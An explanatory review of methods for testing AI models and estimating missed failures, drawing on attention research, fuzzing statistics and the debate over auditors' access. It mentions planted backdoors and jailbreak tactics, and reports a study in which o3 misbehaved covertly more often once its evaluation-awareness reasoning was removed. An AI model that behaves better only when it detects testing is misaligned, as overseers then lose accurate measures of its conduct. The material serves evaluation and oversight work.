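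The main practical obstacle is computing time. The method took about 12 seconds per input on Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B, while detectors that use activations took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. At 12 seconds each, a million messages would occupy one processor for 139 days. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation detector on every input and their own method only on the inputs it flags. Checking the 10,094 alarms in the chatbot example this way would take about 34 hours. The activation detector would need a low threshold, because the slower method would never check the anomalies it missed. The benefit also depends on the two detectors raising different false alarms, which Keenan and colleagues expect but have not measured.

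## How human attention is guided and what it misses

When a detector raises an alarm or a judge flags a transcript, a person usually has to check it. That person also searches selectively, because people see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze and can overlook something in plain view. Vision scientists study both limits by tracking eye movements and counting the targets people miss.

One of the main disputes in attention research is whether conspicuous colours and edges attract the eyes or people look where their goals and knowledge lead them. Neither kind of guidance uses signals from inside the thing being searched, as gradients and activations do when testers search a model. An X-ray, for example, has no gradient for a radiologist to follow. Research on how the brain guides the eyes is therefore not direct evidence for using either internal signals or generic heuristics to test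 AI. Research on what people miss is more relevant, because people also read transcripts and alarms.

### A map of what stands out

*Salience* is how strongly part of a scene stands out from its surroundings to an observer. Itti, Koch and Niebur (1998), in *A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis*, describe a program that calculates it for every location in a picture. The program knows nothing about objects or about what the viewer wants. It works as follows:

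1. It copies the picture at nine resolutions and subtracts coarse copies from fine ones. A bright spot on a dark background survives the subtraction, while a uniform area cancels out. This produces 42 maps of local contrast: 6 for brightness, 12 for colour and 24 for the orientation of edges.
2. It rescales every map to run from 0 to the same maximum M, then multiplies the map by (M − m̄)², where m̄ is the average height of all its peaks except the highest.
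3. It adds up the maps for each kind of feature, normalises the three totals in the same way, and averages them into one salience map.
4. It attends to the highest point on that map. It then suppresses the point for 500 to 900 milliseconds, so that the next-highest point wins.

The second step favours maps with one outstanding peak. Suppose M is 10. If a colour map has one strong peak, at an orange telephone box, and its other peaks average 2, the program multiplies the map by 64. If a brightness map is full of highlights that average 9, the program multiplies it by 1. The telephone box then dominates the total, as it did in one of the photographs Itti and colleagues used.

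The program reproduces two well-known results from experiments on people. When one bar differs from all the others in colour or tilt, the program attends to it first, however many other bars there are. When the target is the only red horizontal bar among red vertical and green horizontal ones, no single map has an outstanding peak, and search time rises in proportion to the number of bars.

### Adding goals and past experience

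The program would look at the same places whether its user was searching for keys or a cat. Guided Search, a model that the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe developed with colleagues, adds what the searcher knows about the target. *Selective Visual Attention in ADHD*, a 2025 review, explains that in this model attention goes to the target's most likely location, based on both salience and the target's known features.

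In a simplified version for the red horizontal bar, each item gets a point for every feature it shares with the target:

| Item | Red | Horizontal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red vertical bar | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Green horizontal bar | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Red horizontal bar (target) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The target now has the highest total, although neither of its features is unique. The brain's estimates are noisy, so another bar will sometimes get a higher total and the searcher will check it first.

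Some properties can't guide attention, because people can't perceive them until they attend to the object. *Perceiving surface reflectance requires attention* uses the latest version of the model, Guided Search 6.0. In this version, the quickly available features form a map, and the searcher then checks items for the other properties in the order set by the map. For instance, a baggage screener might use colour to pick out the metal objects but still have to examine each one to see whether it is a knife.

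In 2012, Awh, Belopolsky and Theeuwes argued that salience and goals don't explain everything that attracts attention. According to *What is Bottom-Up and What is Top-Down in Predictive Coding?*, they added *selection history*, which covers whether an item was relevant or rewarded in the past. *What Can Computational Models Learn From Human Selective Attention?* describes an experiment in which participants first learned that one target earned a larger reward than the others. In a later task, that item still attracted their attention, even though it wasn't conspicuous and was no longer relevant.

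On this view, salience, goals and history feed into a single *priority map*, and attention goes to its highest peak. Egeth (2018), in *Comment on Theeuwes's Characterization of Visual Selection*, objects that history fits under goal-driven control, and that once researchers start adding categories they have no obvious place to stop. Sisk, Remington and Jiang (2018), in *The Risks of Downplaying Top-Down Control*, doubt that every influence feeds into one map, and argue that goals often dominate when several influences compete. They agree that history can direct attention without an explicit goal, so much of the dispute is about how to classify the effect.

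### How well salience predicts gaze

A common test of salience models measures how well they distinguish the places where people looked from other places in the same picture. The score is an AUROC, as for anomaly detectors. *Eye guidance in natural vision* (Tatler, Hayhoe and colleagues, 2011) reports typical scores of 0.55 to 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5. Object locations predict gaze better than salience models do. So do simple habits of eye movement, such as people's tendency to make short jumps and, when viewing pictures, horizontal ones.

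Salience predicts where people look even less well when they are doing a task. Tatler and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants walked through a virtual environment, avoiding some obstacles and deliberately bumping into others. Only 15% of their fixations (the pauses between eye movements) were on the background, but a salience model predicted more than 70%. In ball sports, players look at the spot where the ball is about to arrive. That spot doesn't stand out visually at the time, so no model that uses only the image could predict that they would look there.

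Tatler and colleagues also question the assumption that asking people simply to look at pictures reveals how their eyes behave without a task. Viewers may choose their own task, such as memorising the scene, and the experimenter won't know what it is.

### Surprise

Something can be conspicuous without being informative. A light that keeps blinking on a still background stands out for as long as it blinks, but after a few seconds it tells the viewer nothing new. Itti and Baldi (2009), in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, therefore measure how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs:

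S = Σ P(M | D) · log₂ [P(M | D) / P(M)]

P(M) is the observer's belief in hypothesis M before seeing the data D, and P(M | D) is the belief afterwards. The sum runs over all the hypotheses, or becomes an integral if they form a continuous range. Suppose an observer considers two hypotheses equally likely, and an observation shifts the beliefs to 0.9 and 0.1. The surprise is

0.9 × log₂(1.8) + 0.1 × log₂(0.2) ≈ 0.53

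If the observation had a one-in-a-million chance under each hypothesis, the beliefs would stay at 0.5 and the surprise would be zero. A detector that flags low densities would still flag the observation, although seeing it doesn't help decide between the hypotheses.

To test the idea, Itti and Baldi tracked the eyes of eight people watching 50 clips of street scenes, television and video games. Of the 10,192 *saccades* (quick jumps between fixations) they recorded, 72% landed on places more surprising than average. When all four viewers of a clip looked at the same place, the figure was 84%. On a measure of how far the viewers' choices differed from random ones, surprise scored nearly 20% higher than salience and 60% higher than the best measure that ignored motion.

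*Of bits and wows* (Baldi and Itti, 2010) gives a score that is easier to interpret. On a scale where chance is 0.5, a simple contrast measure scored 0.6, surprise 0.7, and the gaze of other viewers 0.8. With other viewers' gaze as the ceiling, surprise achieved about two-thirds of the possible improvement over chance. But the participants were watching a screen, and the walking experiment suggests that such results may not extend to people performing a task.

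The program also calculated surprise only from low-level features such as colour and motion, so it couldn't account for a viewer's surprise at a goalkeeper scoring. And more surprise doesn't always attract more attention. In *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information* (2022), Wu, Blanchard and colleagues found that monkeys, much like people, attended most to moderately surprising events.

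### Meaning

Salient places are often meaningful too. A face, for example, usually contrasts with its background, so a salience model may predict that people will look at it without identifying the reason. *Meaning and Attentional Guidance in Scenes* (Henderson, Hayes and colleagues, 2019) reviews experiments that tried to separate salience from meaning. The researchers cut photographs into small overlapping circles and asked online workers, who never saw the whole scene, to rate how informative or recognisable each circle was. They averaged the ratings to make a *meaning map* in the same format as a salience map.

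In the first experiment, 65 people viewed 40 scenes for 12 seconds each. Meaning and salience had a correlation of 0.80, so researchers could easily mistake one for the other. Meaning accounted for 53% of the variation in where people looked and salience for 38%, with 34 percentage points shared between them. Meaning alone explained another 19 points, while salience alone explained only 4, which wasn't statistically significant. Meaning was the better predictor from the first fixation, which counts against the idea that salience guides the eyes until the viewer has understood the scene.

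In two later experiments, participants rated the brightness of a scene or counted its bright patches, so the scene's meaning was irrelevant to the task. Meaning still predicted gaze better than visual salience did. When Henderson and colleagues controlled for the overlap between the two, only meaning explained where people looked.

Pedziwiatr, Kümmerer and colleagues (2021), in *There is no evidence that meaning maps capture semantic information*, found that meaning maps predict gaze no better than a neural network that uses complex visual features but no ratings of meaning. When they altered the meaning of scenes, people's gaze changed, but the maps didn't reflect this. *Semantic object-scene inconsistencies affect eye movements* reports that newer maps, which take the whole scene into account, didn't correctly predict the effect of out-of-place objects either.

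Henderson, Hayes and colleagues reply in *Meaning maps capture the density of local semantic features in scenes* (2021) that the maps can miss whether an object belongs in its scene and still capture other kinds of meaning. They also argue that the network's equal success doesn't prove that the maps contain only visual features. This is fair, because the network learned from human eye movements and may have learned to respond to faces and other meaningful things. What the maps measure is still unsettled, but neither side's results support simple contrast as the main guide of attention.

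The viewer's purpose may matter more than the meaning of each part of a scene. In *Eye movements during free viewing to maximize scene understanding*, viewers looked most at people, and often at the objects needed to understand what was happening. Simple salience, meaning maps and a neural network trained on eye movements all underestimated how often viewers looked at those objects.

### Looking without noticing

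Knowing where someone will look isn't enough to predict what they will notice. In *inattentional blindness*, a person fails to notice something visible because their attention is on something else. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* calls an experiment by Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) perhaps the best-known example in radiology. Radiologists searched five sets of lung scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. The researchers had put a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last set.

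Of the 24 radiologists, 20 didn't report the gorilla, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. Someone checking only the eye-tracking record would have concluded that those 12 had covered the area.

Expertise doesn't reliably prevent such misses. The radiologists did slightly better than untrained people, since none of the 25 who tried the same task saw the gorilla. But in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a gorilla in one of the fingerprints that participants had to match, and professional analysts missed a large gorilla more often than novices did. Robson and Tangen interpret this as a likely sign of skill, since the analysts were filtering out information that didn't help them match the prints.

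Missing a gorilla does not harm a patient, but some of the other radiology experiments in the review used unexpected findings that did matter to a diagnosis, such as a large breast mass. The same filtering is dangerous in those cases, because an expert who looks only for the expected problem may discard evidence of a different one.

### Rare targets

People also miss things they are looking for, and they miss a larger share when those things seldom appear (the *low-prevalence effect*). Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that volunteers missed 7% of targets that appeared in half the pictures but 30% of targets that appeared in one picture in a hundred.

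*Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes an experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe on the same effect. Specialists missed 30% of a set of cancers when they read the images during their clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers in a test where cancer was common. One of the researchers warns in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that the cases weren't chosen to measure a hospital's overall performance. The article puts the usual miss rate in breast screening at 20% to 30% and suggests that low prevalence could explain about half of those misses.

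A particular target can be rare even when its category is common. Many players of a baggage-screening game were looking for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found these items only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Mitroff and Biggs, who analysed the data in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, note that some signs of breast cancer are just as rare, including one that appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms. The rarest items in the game may also have been harder to recognise, but the results fit the experiments that varied only how often a target appeared.

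When targets are rare, people typically make fewer correct detections but also fewer false alarms, which suggests that they demand stronger evidence before reporting a target (Cox, 2026, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*). They also seem to give up sooner when they haven't found one.

To see the effect of demanding more evidence, suppose a reader gives each image a suspicion score. The scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for normal images and on 2 for images with a target.

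| Reader reports scores above | Targets missed | Normal images wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 7% |

The second reader is just as good at telling the images apart, and could find more targets by lowering the threshold for reporting one and accepting more false alarms. A lower threshold wouldn't help a reader who gives up early, because that reader has no evidence about the parts of the image they never examined.

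Cox contrasts the low-prevalence effect with *prevalence-induced concept change*, in which people stretch a category as examples of it become rarer. For example, someone looking for blue dots may start calling purple ones blue. Rarity can lead to too many reports as well as too few, and Cox examines whether feedback affects which occurs.

### Attempts to reduce the misses

Telling people to be more careful probably won't help much, since the *Scientific American* article notes that they have little voluntary control over the effect. Letting them correct their last response is more promising. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that allowing corrections greatly reduced their misses. This suggests that many of the misses were hasty responses that people recognised as wrong a moment later.

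Letting people correct their responses didn't work for every type of rare target, as Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe reported in a follow-up, *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed* (2009). Correction helps only when the person has noticed the target.

Another remedy is to insert extra trials with known targets and tell people afterwards whether they were right. This reduces the low-prevalence effect, but in an experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared in the extra trials. Practice on one kind of rare target may therefore do little to help people find another.

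Having someone look again should help with misses that happen by chance. Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, report that people reliably miss 5% to 10% of clearly visible targets even when simply searching for a letter T among Ls. In earlier work on this task, people who missed a target once tended to be no more likely to miss it when they saw the same display again. If two looks each miss 10% of targets and the misses are independent, together they miss only 1%. But two radiologists concentrating on nodules may both miss the gorilla, just as two similar anomaly detectors tend to fail on the same tasks.

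### After a first find, and after a prompt

Finding one abnormality in an image can make radiologists less likely to notice others, as *Inattentional blindness in medicine* notes. Researchers call this *satisfaction of search*. Radiologists may stop too soon because they feel the job is done, as the name implies, or they may keep searching but look mainly for more of what they just found, such as fractures. Asking them to continue would help in the first case, while the second calls for a separate search for other kinds of abnormality.

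Computer prompts that mark places a program finds suspicious can have a similar effect. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) had 20 readers judge 60 sets of mammograms, half of them with cancer, using a program's prompts, while another 19 judged the same sets without prompts. The readers with prompts found fewer cancers, and the gap was widest for cancers the program failed to mark correctly.

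The researchers deliberately included an unusually large share of cases in which the program was wrong, so the experiment doesn't show that prompts reduce detection overall. It also compared two different groups of readers. Even so, it suggests that readers may treat an unmarked area as one the program has cleared, a drawback that the program's own accuracy figures don't measure.

### Reading flagged transcripts and rare alarms

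Someone who reviews alarms from a deployed chatbot faces the conditions that produced the low-prevalence effect. In the earlier example of a million messages, about one alarm in 106 was real, close to the 1% prevalence at which Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's volunteers missed 30% of targets. A reviewer with the same miss rate would recognise only about 67 of the 95 real alarms.

Filtering the alarms first could therefore help the reviewer recognise real ones, as well as save time. With the second, independent detector from that example, nearly half the alarms were real. At the volunteers' 7% miss rate for common targets, the reviewer would recognise about 84 of the 90 real alarms left, which more than makes up for the five that the second detector lost. These figures are only illustrative, since reading a transcript takes minutes and involves judgement, while a typical laboratory trial takes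 seconds. In *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, Paavola and Moore (2025) raise a similar concern about people who watch continuously for rare events, such as lifeguards, because most experiments use separate trials with still pictures.

Highlighted passages and summaries may act like the prompts on a mammogram. A reviewer who sees that a judge has flagged turn 12 for flattery may read that turn carefully and skim the rest. The AuditBench agents that read audit summaries likewise asked the target fewer questions. A team could have reviewers read some transcripts before seeing any flags, then compare what they find with and without the flags. It could also ask them to keep reading after the first failure and to make a separate pass for other kinds of failure. The wording of reviewers' instructions probably matters too, as the wording of red-teaming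 instructions did for attacker models.

*Don't blink* (Kates, Perche and colleagues, 2021), the experiment closest to transcript review, asked doctors to interpret four written radiology reports, one of which contained an unexpected item, either a medical finding in the wrong place or a quotation from the television series *Doctor Who*. A team that reviews transcripts could borrow the design by hiding an unrelated failure, such as a leaked password, in a conversation flagged for flattery. This would test whether reviewers notice a failure that nobody told them to look for, which adding more examples of flattery would not do.

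## Estimating what was missed and dividing the budget

A tester who has found 40 failures can't tell from that list whether the model has 50 or 5,000. Land and Bartolo avoided this problem by testing a whole vocabulary, but a tester working with prompts or conversations has to estimate the total. Four checks help, and they require much less access to the model than the signals they check.

### A random arm at equal cost

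The tester runs the search twice with the same proposals and judge, choosing once with the signal and once at random. A random-choice run like this showed that most of the value probes' lead over Petri came from branching.

Each arm should get the same amount of time or money, which usually means running different numbers of tests. Suppose reading activations makes each conversation take 25% longer. In 100 machine-hours, the guided arm runs 400 conversations and finds 36 failures, while the random arm runs 500 and finds 25. The guided arm finds 1.8 times as many failures per conversation but only 1.44 times as many per hour.

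Even that advantage could be luck. The standard error of the difference between two such counts is roughly the square root of their sum, here √61 ≈ 7.8, and the difference is only 11. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six. If the rates stayed the same for 1,000 hours, the counts would be 360 and 250, and the gap of 110 would be more than four standard errors. The tester should also read the failures that only the random arm found, since they may be of a kind the signal doesn't detect.

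### Planted failures

Randomly chosen tests seldom find rare failures, so they provide little evidence about whether the signal would find them. The tester can instead plant failures and check how many the signal finds. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes this idea in software security, where a team inserts vulnerabilities to learn how often its testers find them. An AI tester can fine-tune copies of a model to misbehave, as in AuditBench, or add faulty replies to a batch of transcripts.

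The results should be broken down by kind. In this invented example, the tester planted 20 failures of each of three kinds:

| Kind of failure | Found by an uncertainty signal | Found by a novelty rule |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 18 | 12 |
| Leaked passwords | 15 | 10 |
| Backdoor with a rare trigger | 1 | 12 |
| All 60 | 34 | 34 |

Both methods have an overall recall of 57%, but the uncertainty signal finds only 5% of the backdoors. The overall figure also depends on how many of each kind the tester planted. Even the recall for each kind is a rough estimate, because finding one of 20 backdoors is compatible with a true recall from about 0.1% to 25%.

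Real differences between kinds can be just as large. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6's findings with those of Snyk's code scanner. The model found all the SQL injection flaws on the scanner's list, half the path traversal flaws (which expose files outside a permitted folder) and none of the insecure connections. These figures measure agreement with the scanner more than true recall, because the scanner's list isn't a complete record of the flaws.

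Planting too many failures in one place can also distort the result. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B found 94% of vulnerabilities in C files with one vulnerability each, but only 46% in files with nine. A tester should therefore plant about as many failures per transcript as real use would produce.

Planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones, as the results on distilled models suggested. They are also limited to the kinds of failure that someone has already thought of.

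### Failure types seen only once

The *Good–Turing estimator* needs no planted failures. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied it to fuzzing by treating a test campaign like an ecologist's survey of a forest. Each test is an animal caught, and each type of behaviour is a species. The chance that the next test reveals a new type is roughly

U ≈ f₁ / n

where n is the number of tests and f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once. If 1,000 tests reveal four failure types once each, along with others seen more often, U is 4/1,000, or 0.4%. The tester can expect to run about 250 more tests before seeing a new type.

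This works because any of the 1,000 tests could just as easily have come last. The last test would reveal a new type only if no other test had revealed that type. Four tests meet this condition, so a typical last test has about a 0.4% chance of revealing a new type.

A related formula, Chao1, estimates the total number of types from f₁ and the number of types seen exactly twice, f₂. For large n, it adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number of types already found. If the tester has found 12 types, with four seen once and two seen twice, the estimate is 12 + 16/4 = 16, so about four types remain unfound.

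Böhme ran AFL on an image library for a week. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had found 4,944 paths through the program, including 447 it had seen only once and 70 it had seen twice. Each new input therefore had about a 7 in a million chance of finding a new path, and the Chao1 estimate of the total was about 6,370. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408. The early estimate correctly indicated that many paths remained, but it was about 18% higher than the later one.

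These estimates apply only to inputs like those the search generates. If all 1,000 tests were medical questions in English, the 0.4% doesn't apply to legal questions or to questions in Bengali. If the search never goes beyond 30 turns, the estimate doesn't apply to longer conversations.

A small sample also leaves a lot of uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states a guarantee for independent tests: with probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate is within

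1/n + 2.42 · √(ln(4/γ) / n)

of the true chance. For 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, that is 16 percentage points, so the guarantee only rules out a true chance above about 16.5%. It has to hold for every possible distribution, and the usual error is much smaller, but an estimate based on four sightings is still rough.

Guidance causes a more serious problem because a guided search changes what it tests as it learns, so its chance of finding a particular failure can rise over time. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimators substantially understate the remaining risk in guided campaigns, although Böhme's first trials, on six programs, had suggested that they worked reasonably well for AFL. An engineer who stopped when the estimate looked low enough might have needed a campaign orders of magnitude longer. A tester can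 avoid this underestimate by applying Good–Turing to the random arm, but the result estimates the random arm's chance of a discovery, not the guided search's.

The estimate can also be too high if one test reveals many linked things at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes a program whose 100th run takes a long, unfamiliar path. The number of code blocks seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and Good–Turing gives 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. The paper's method instead counts the runs that contain at least one such block, of which there are three, so the estimate is 3%. On real programs, its median error was a fifth of Good–Turing's. For similar reasons, a tester should count a long conversation that reveals six new failure types as one discovery.

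### Two searches of the same model

*Capture–recapture* uses the overlap between two searches. Suppose one search finds 40 failures and another finds 30, with 12 on both lists. The first search found 12 of the second's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the failures, there must be 40/0.4 = 100. The general formula is

N ≈ n₁ · n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the overlap. The two searches found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different failures, so about 42 remain unseen. Chapman's version of the formula, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, corrects for small samples and gives about 97.

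Software engineers have long used capture-recapture to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection, treating each inspector's list as a capture. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes an early application to 13 review sessions, where nobody could check the estimates because the true number of defects was unknown.

The formula assumes that one search finding a failure doesn't change the chance that the other will find it. A shared blind spot breaks this assumption. Suppose the model has 50 more failures that appear only after 40 turns, and both searches stop at 30 turns. Neither search finds them, so the estimate stays at 100 although the true total is 150.

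The estimate can also be too low when both searches could find every failure but find some much more easily than others. Suppose there are 50 easy failures, of which each search finds 60%, and 50 hard ones, of which each finds 10%. Each search finds 35 failures, and on average 18.5 of them are on both lists. The formula gives 35 × 35/18.5 ≈ 66 instead of the true 100. The estimate is too high when the searches specialise in different failures. For example, if a gradient search finds mostly gibberish attacks and a text search finds mostly persuasive ones, few failures will be on both lists.

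Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method where the true total was known, although the missing items were log entries, not failures. In one simulation, the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that a third record couldn't capture. The 95% intervals then contained the true total only 19% of the time, and they were hardly wider than before, so an auditor would have had no warning.

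Theodoro's live experiment suggests adding a source that doesn't fail along with the others. Two sets of logs could lose entries during the same outages, but a record of the environment's final state didn't depend on the logs. With all three sources, the interval contained the true total in 269 of the 277 runs that passed integrity checks, compared with only 10 without the final-state record. Someone testing a chatbot could likewise supplement the lists from two automated searches with one compiled very differently, such as a list of user complaints.

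The estimate also depends on how the tester matches failures across the lists. If the tester treats two different kinds of flattery as the same failure, the overlap grows and the estimate falls.

### Dividing 1,000 tests

Suppose a tester has 10,000 inputs and can afford to test 1,000. A signal favours 1,000 of them, which contain 90 failures. The other 9,000 contain 10. The tester doesn't know any of these failure counts. The table gives the expected number of failures found by three ways of spending the budget:

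| Tests | Among the favoured 1,000 | Among the other 9,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All on favoured inputs | 90 | 0 |
| All at random | 9 | 1 |
| 800 on favoured inputs, 200 on others | 72 | 0.2 |

Following the signal finds nine times as many failures as choosing at random. Moving 200 tests to the other inputs costs 18 failures and will probably gain none. Each of those tests has a 10 in 9,000 chance of finding a failure, so the chance that all 200 find nothing is

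(1 − 10/9,000)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.80

Random tests that find no failures still help bound the failure rate. If a share p of the other inputs fail, the chance that 200 random tests of them all pass is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%, so the tester can put a 95% upper bound of about 1.5% on the failure rate among those inputs. When n random tests all pass, this bound is roughly 3/n.

The bound allows up to about 135 failures among the 9,000 inputs, far more than the actual 10. But a tester who spent the whole budget on the favoured inputs would have no bound, and thousands of the others could fail. The 200 tests are good at detecting a large blind spot. If 3% of the other inputs failed, that would be 270 failures, three times as many as among the favoured inputs. The 200 tests would find about six of these, with only a 0.2% chance of finding none.

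Reducing the bound to 0.15% would take 2,000 tests, twice the whole budget. A developer who only wants failures to fix may reasonably use nearly the whole budget on tests guided by the signal. An auditor who has to report how often a model fails needs more tests outside that group. In either case, running the tests outside that group early leaves time to redirect the rest of the budget if they find failures.

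### Mixing signals

A second signal should find failures that the first one misses, even if its overall score is no better. In the example with planted failures, the uncertainty signal and the novelty rule each found 34 of 60 (57%). If their misses are independent within each kind of failure, using both would find about 82% with twice the budget. Two uncertainty scores that miss the same failures would still find only 57%. AutoAttack's random search finds failures that its gradient attacks miss, whereas two detectors based on activation distance tend to fail on the same tasks.

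Testers can also use signals in sequence. Casper and colleagues describe hybrid attacks, which use the result of one method as the starting point for another. For example, a tester could use a text search to find a persuasive prompt and then a gradient search to adjust its tokens. Casper and colleagues also cite evidence that people find vulnerabilities more easily with a combination of attacks than with one.

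When a signal's rate of new finds falls, the tester should switch to another signal. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues give the example of stopping a fuzzer when it covers fewer than 10 new branches in 15 minutes. The time since the last discovery is a poor measure of this rate. After 24 hours of Böhme's AFL run, the fuzzer had found its latest new path only 31 seconds earlier, but the Good–Turing estimate of the expected wait for another was about 15 minutes.

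The comparison should account for how long each test takes. Suppose that in their last 1,000 tests each, signal A found two new failure types at 10 seconds per test, and signal B found four at 15 seconds per test. A takes 5,000 seconds per new type and B takes 3,750, so B is the better choice although its tests are slower.

A program can make this decision continuously. *Bandit* algorithms, named after slot machines, divide tests between several options, favouring those that have worked well while still trying the others. In *Make out like a (Multi-Armed) Bandit*, Luo, Herrera and colleagues (2023) use one to choose which files a fuzzer mutates next. They designed it to avoid the heavy computation of earlier learning methods, which slows a fuzzer down. *autofz* (2023) measures the recent progress of several fuzzers on a program and gives more computing time to those doing well. It did better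 than individual fuzzers on most of the programs tested.

The closest evidence from language models comes from Zymet and colleagues' bandit for combining jailbreak tactics. In its exploratory setting, the bandit succeeded on more distinct requests than random choice did. But it learned which prompts to try within one collection, so the result doesn't show that a bandit can divide a budget well between methods such as gradients, probes and novelty.

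A bandit should be rewarded for finding new types of failure, so that it doesn't collapse as a success-only search does. Even then, it would probably stop testing inputs that the signal doesn't favour. In the budget example, it would find 72 failures in 800 favoured inputs and most likely none in the 200 others. Those 200 tests are useful because they provide an upper bound, but the bandit's reward doesn't include this. A tester should therefore reserve a fixed share of the budget for unguided tests, such as the 20% in the example, and let the bandit divide the rest.

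### The dispute over auditors' access

Casper and colleagues argue that outside auditors need more than black-box access, because black-box tests can show a failure exists but can't rule one out without further assumptions. Black-box auditors also can't test a model separately from its safety filters, and a developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have documents and training data as well as white-box access, partly because seeing the results of a developer's own tests helps auditors look elsewhere.

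Developers have reasons to refuse deeper access. According to Charnock and colleagues, an evaluator could use output probabilities to work out a model's size and design, or carry knowledge from one company to another. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum and notes that it works on any kind of model, carries fewer risks than deeper access and lets evaluators test how the system would behave in practice.

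That last advantage is weaker if a model recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that when researchers removed thoughts about being evaluated from the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3, the model's rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Black-box access wouldn't have allowed this edit. If a model behaves better during tests, all the estimates described here will also be too low.

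Apollo is not neutral here, since it carries out such evaluations itself, but the experiment supports its case for access to a model's reasoning and activations. Access is useful only if it improves results, though, and the white-box tools in AuditBench often didn't help. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes the general point in its title.

Casper and colleagues suggest ways to limit leaks. Auditors could run white-box tests through an interface that never releases the weights, or work in a secure room at the developer's offices. They could also write their tests on a mock model and have the developer run them on the real one. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes secure hardware that would release measurements of a model's internals without revealing its weights.

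Outside evaluators' access to models grew considerably during 2026. In 2025, they had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the EU's code of practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that OpenAI's longest testing period was two to three weeks, with some access to models without safety filters. From February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models with unedited reasoning (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR).

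In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The six-person team can use internal tools, but Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Under one, six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company with limited access, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they may publish those limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House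 says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

These arrangements cover a few evaluators at a few companies. Other testers can combine judges, varied prompts and repeated sampling with attacks computed on open models. Random arms and Good–Turing and capture–recapture estimates require only inputs and results. A tester without fine-tuning access can still plant failures in transcripts.

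A developer can also help without giving an outside tester access to the model's internals, by sharing the list of failures its own red team found. If that list has 40 failures, the tester's has 30, and 12 are on both, they can estimate how many failures both teams missed. The tester should finish searching before seeing the developer's list, because reading it first would change where they look.
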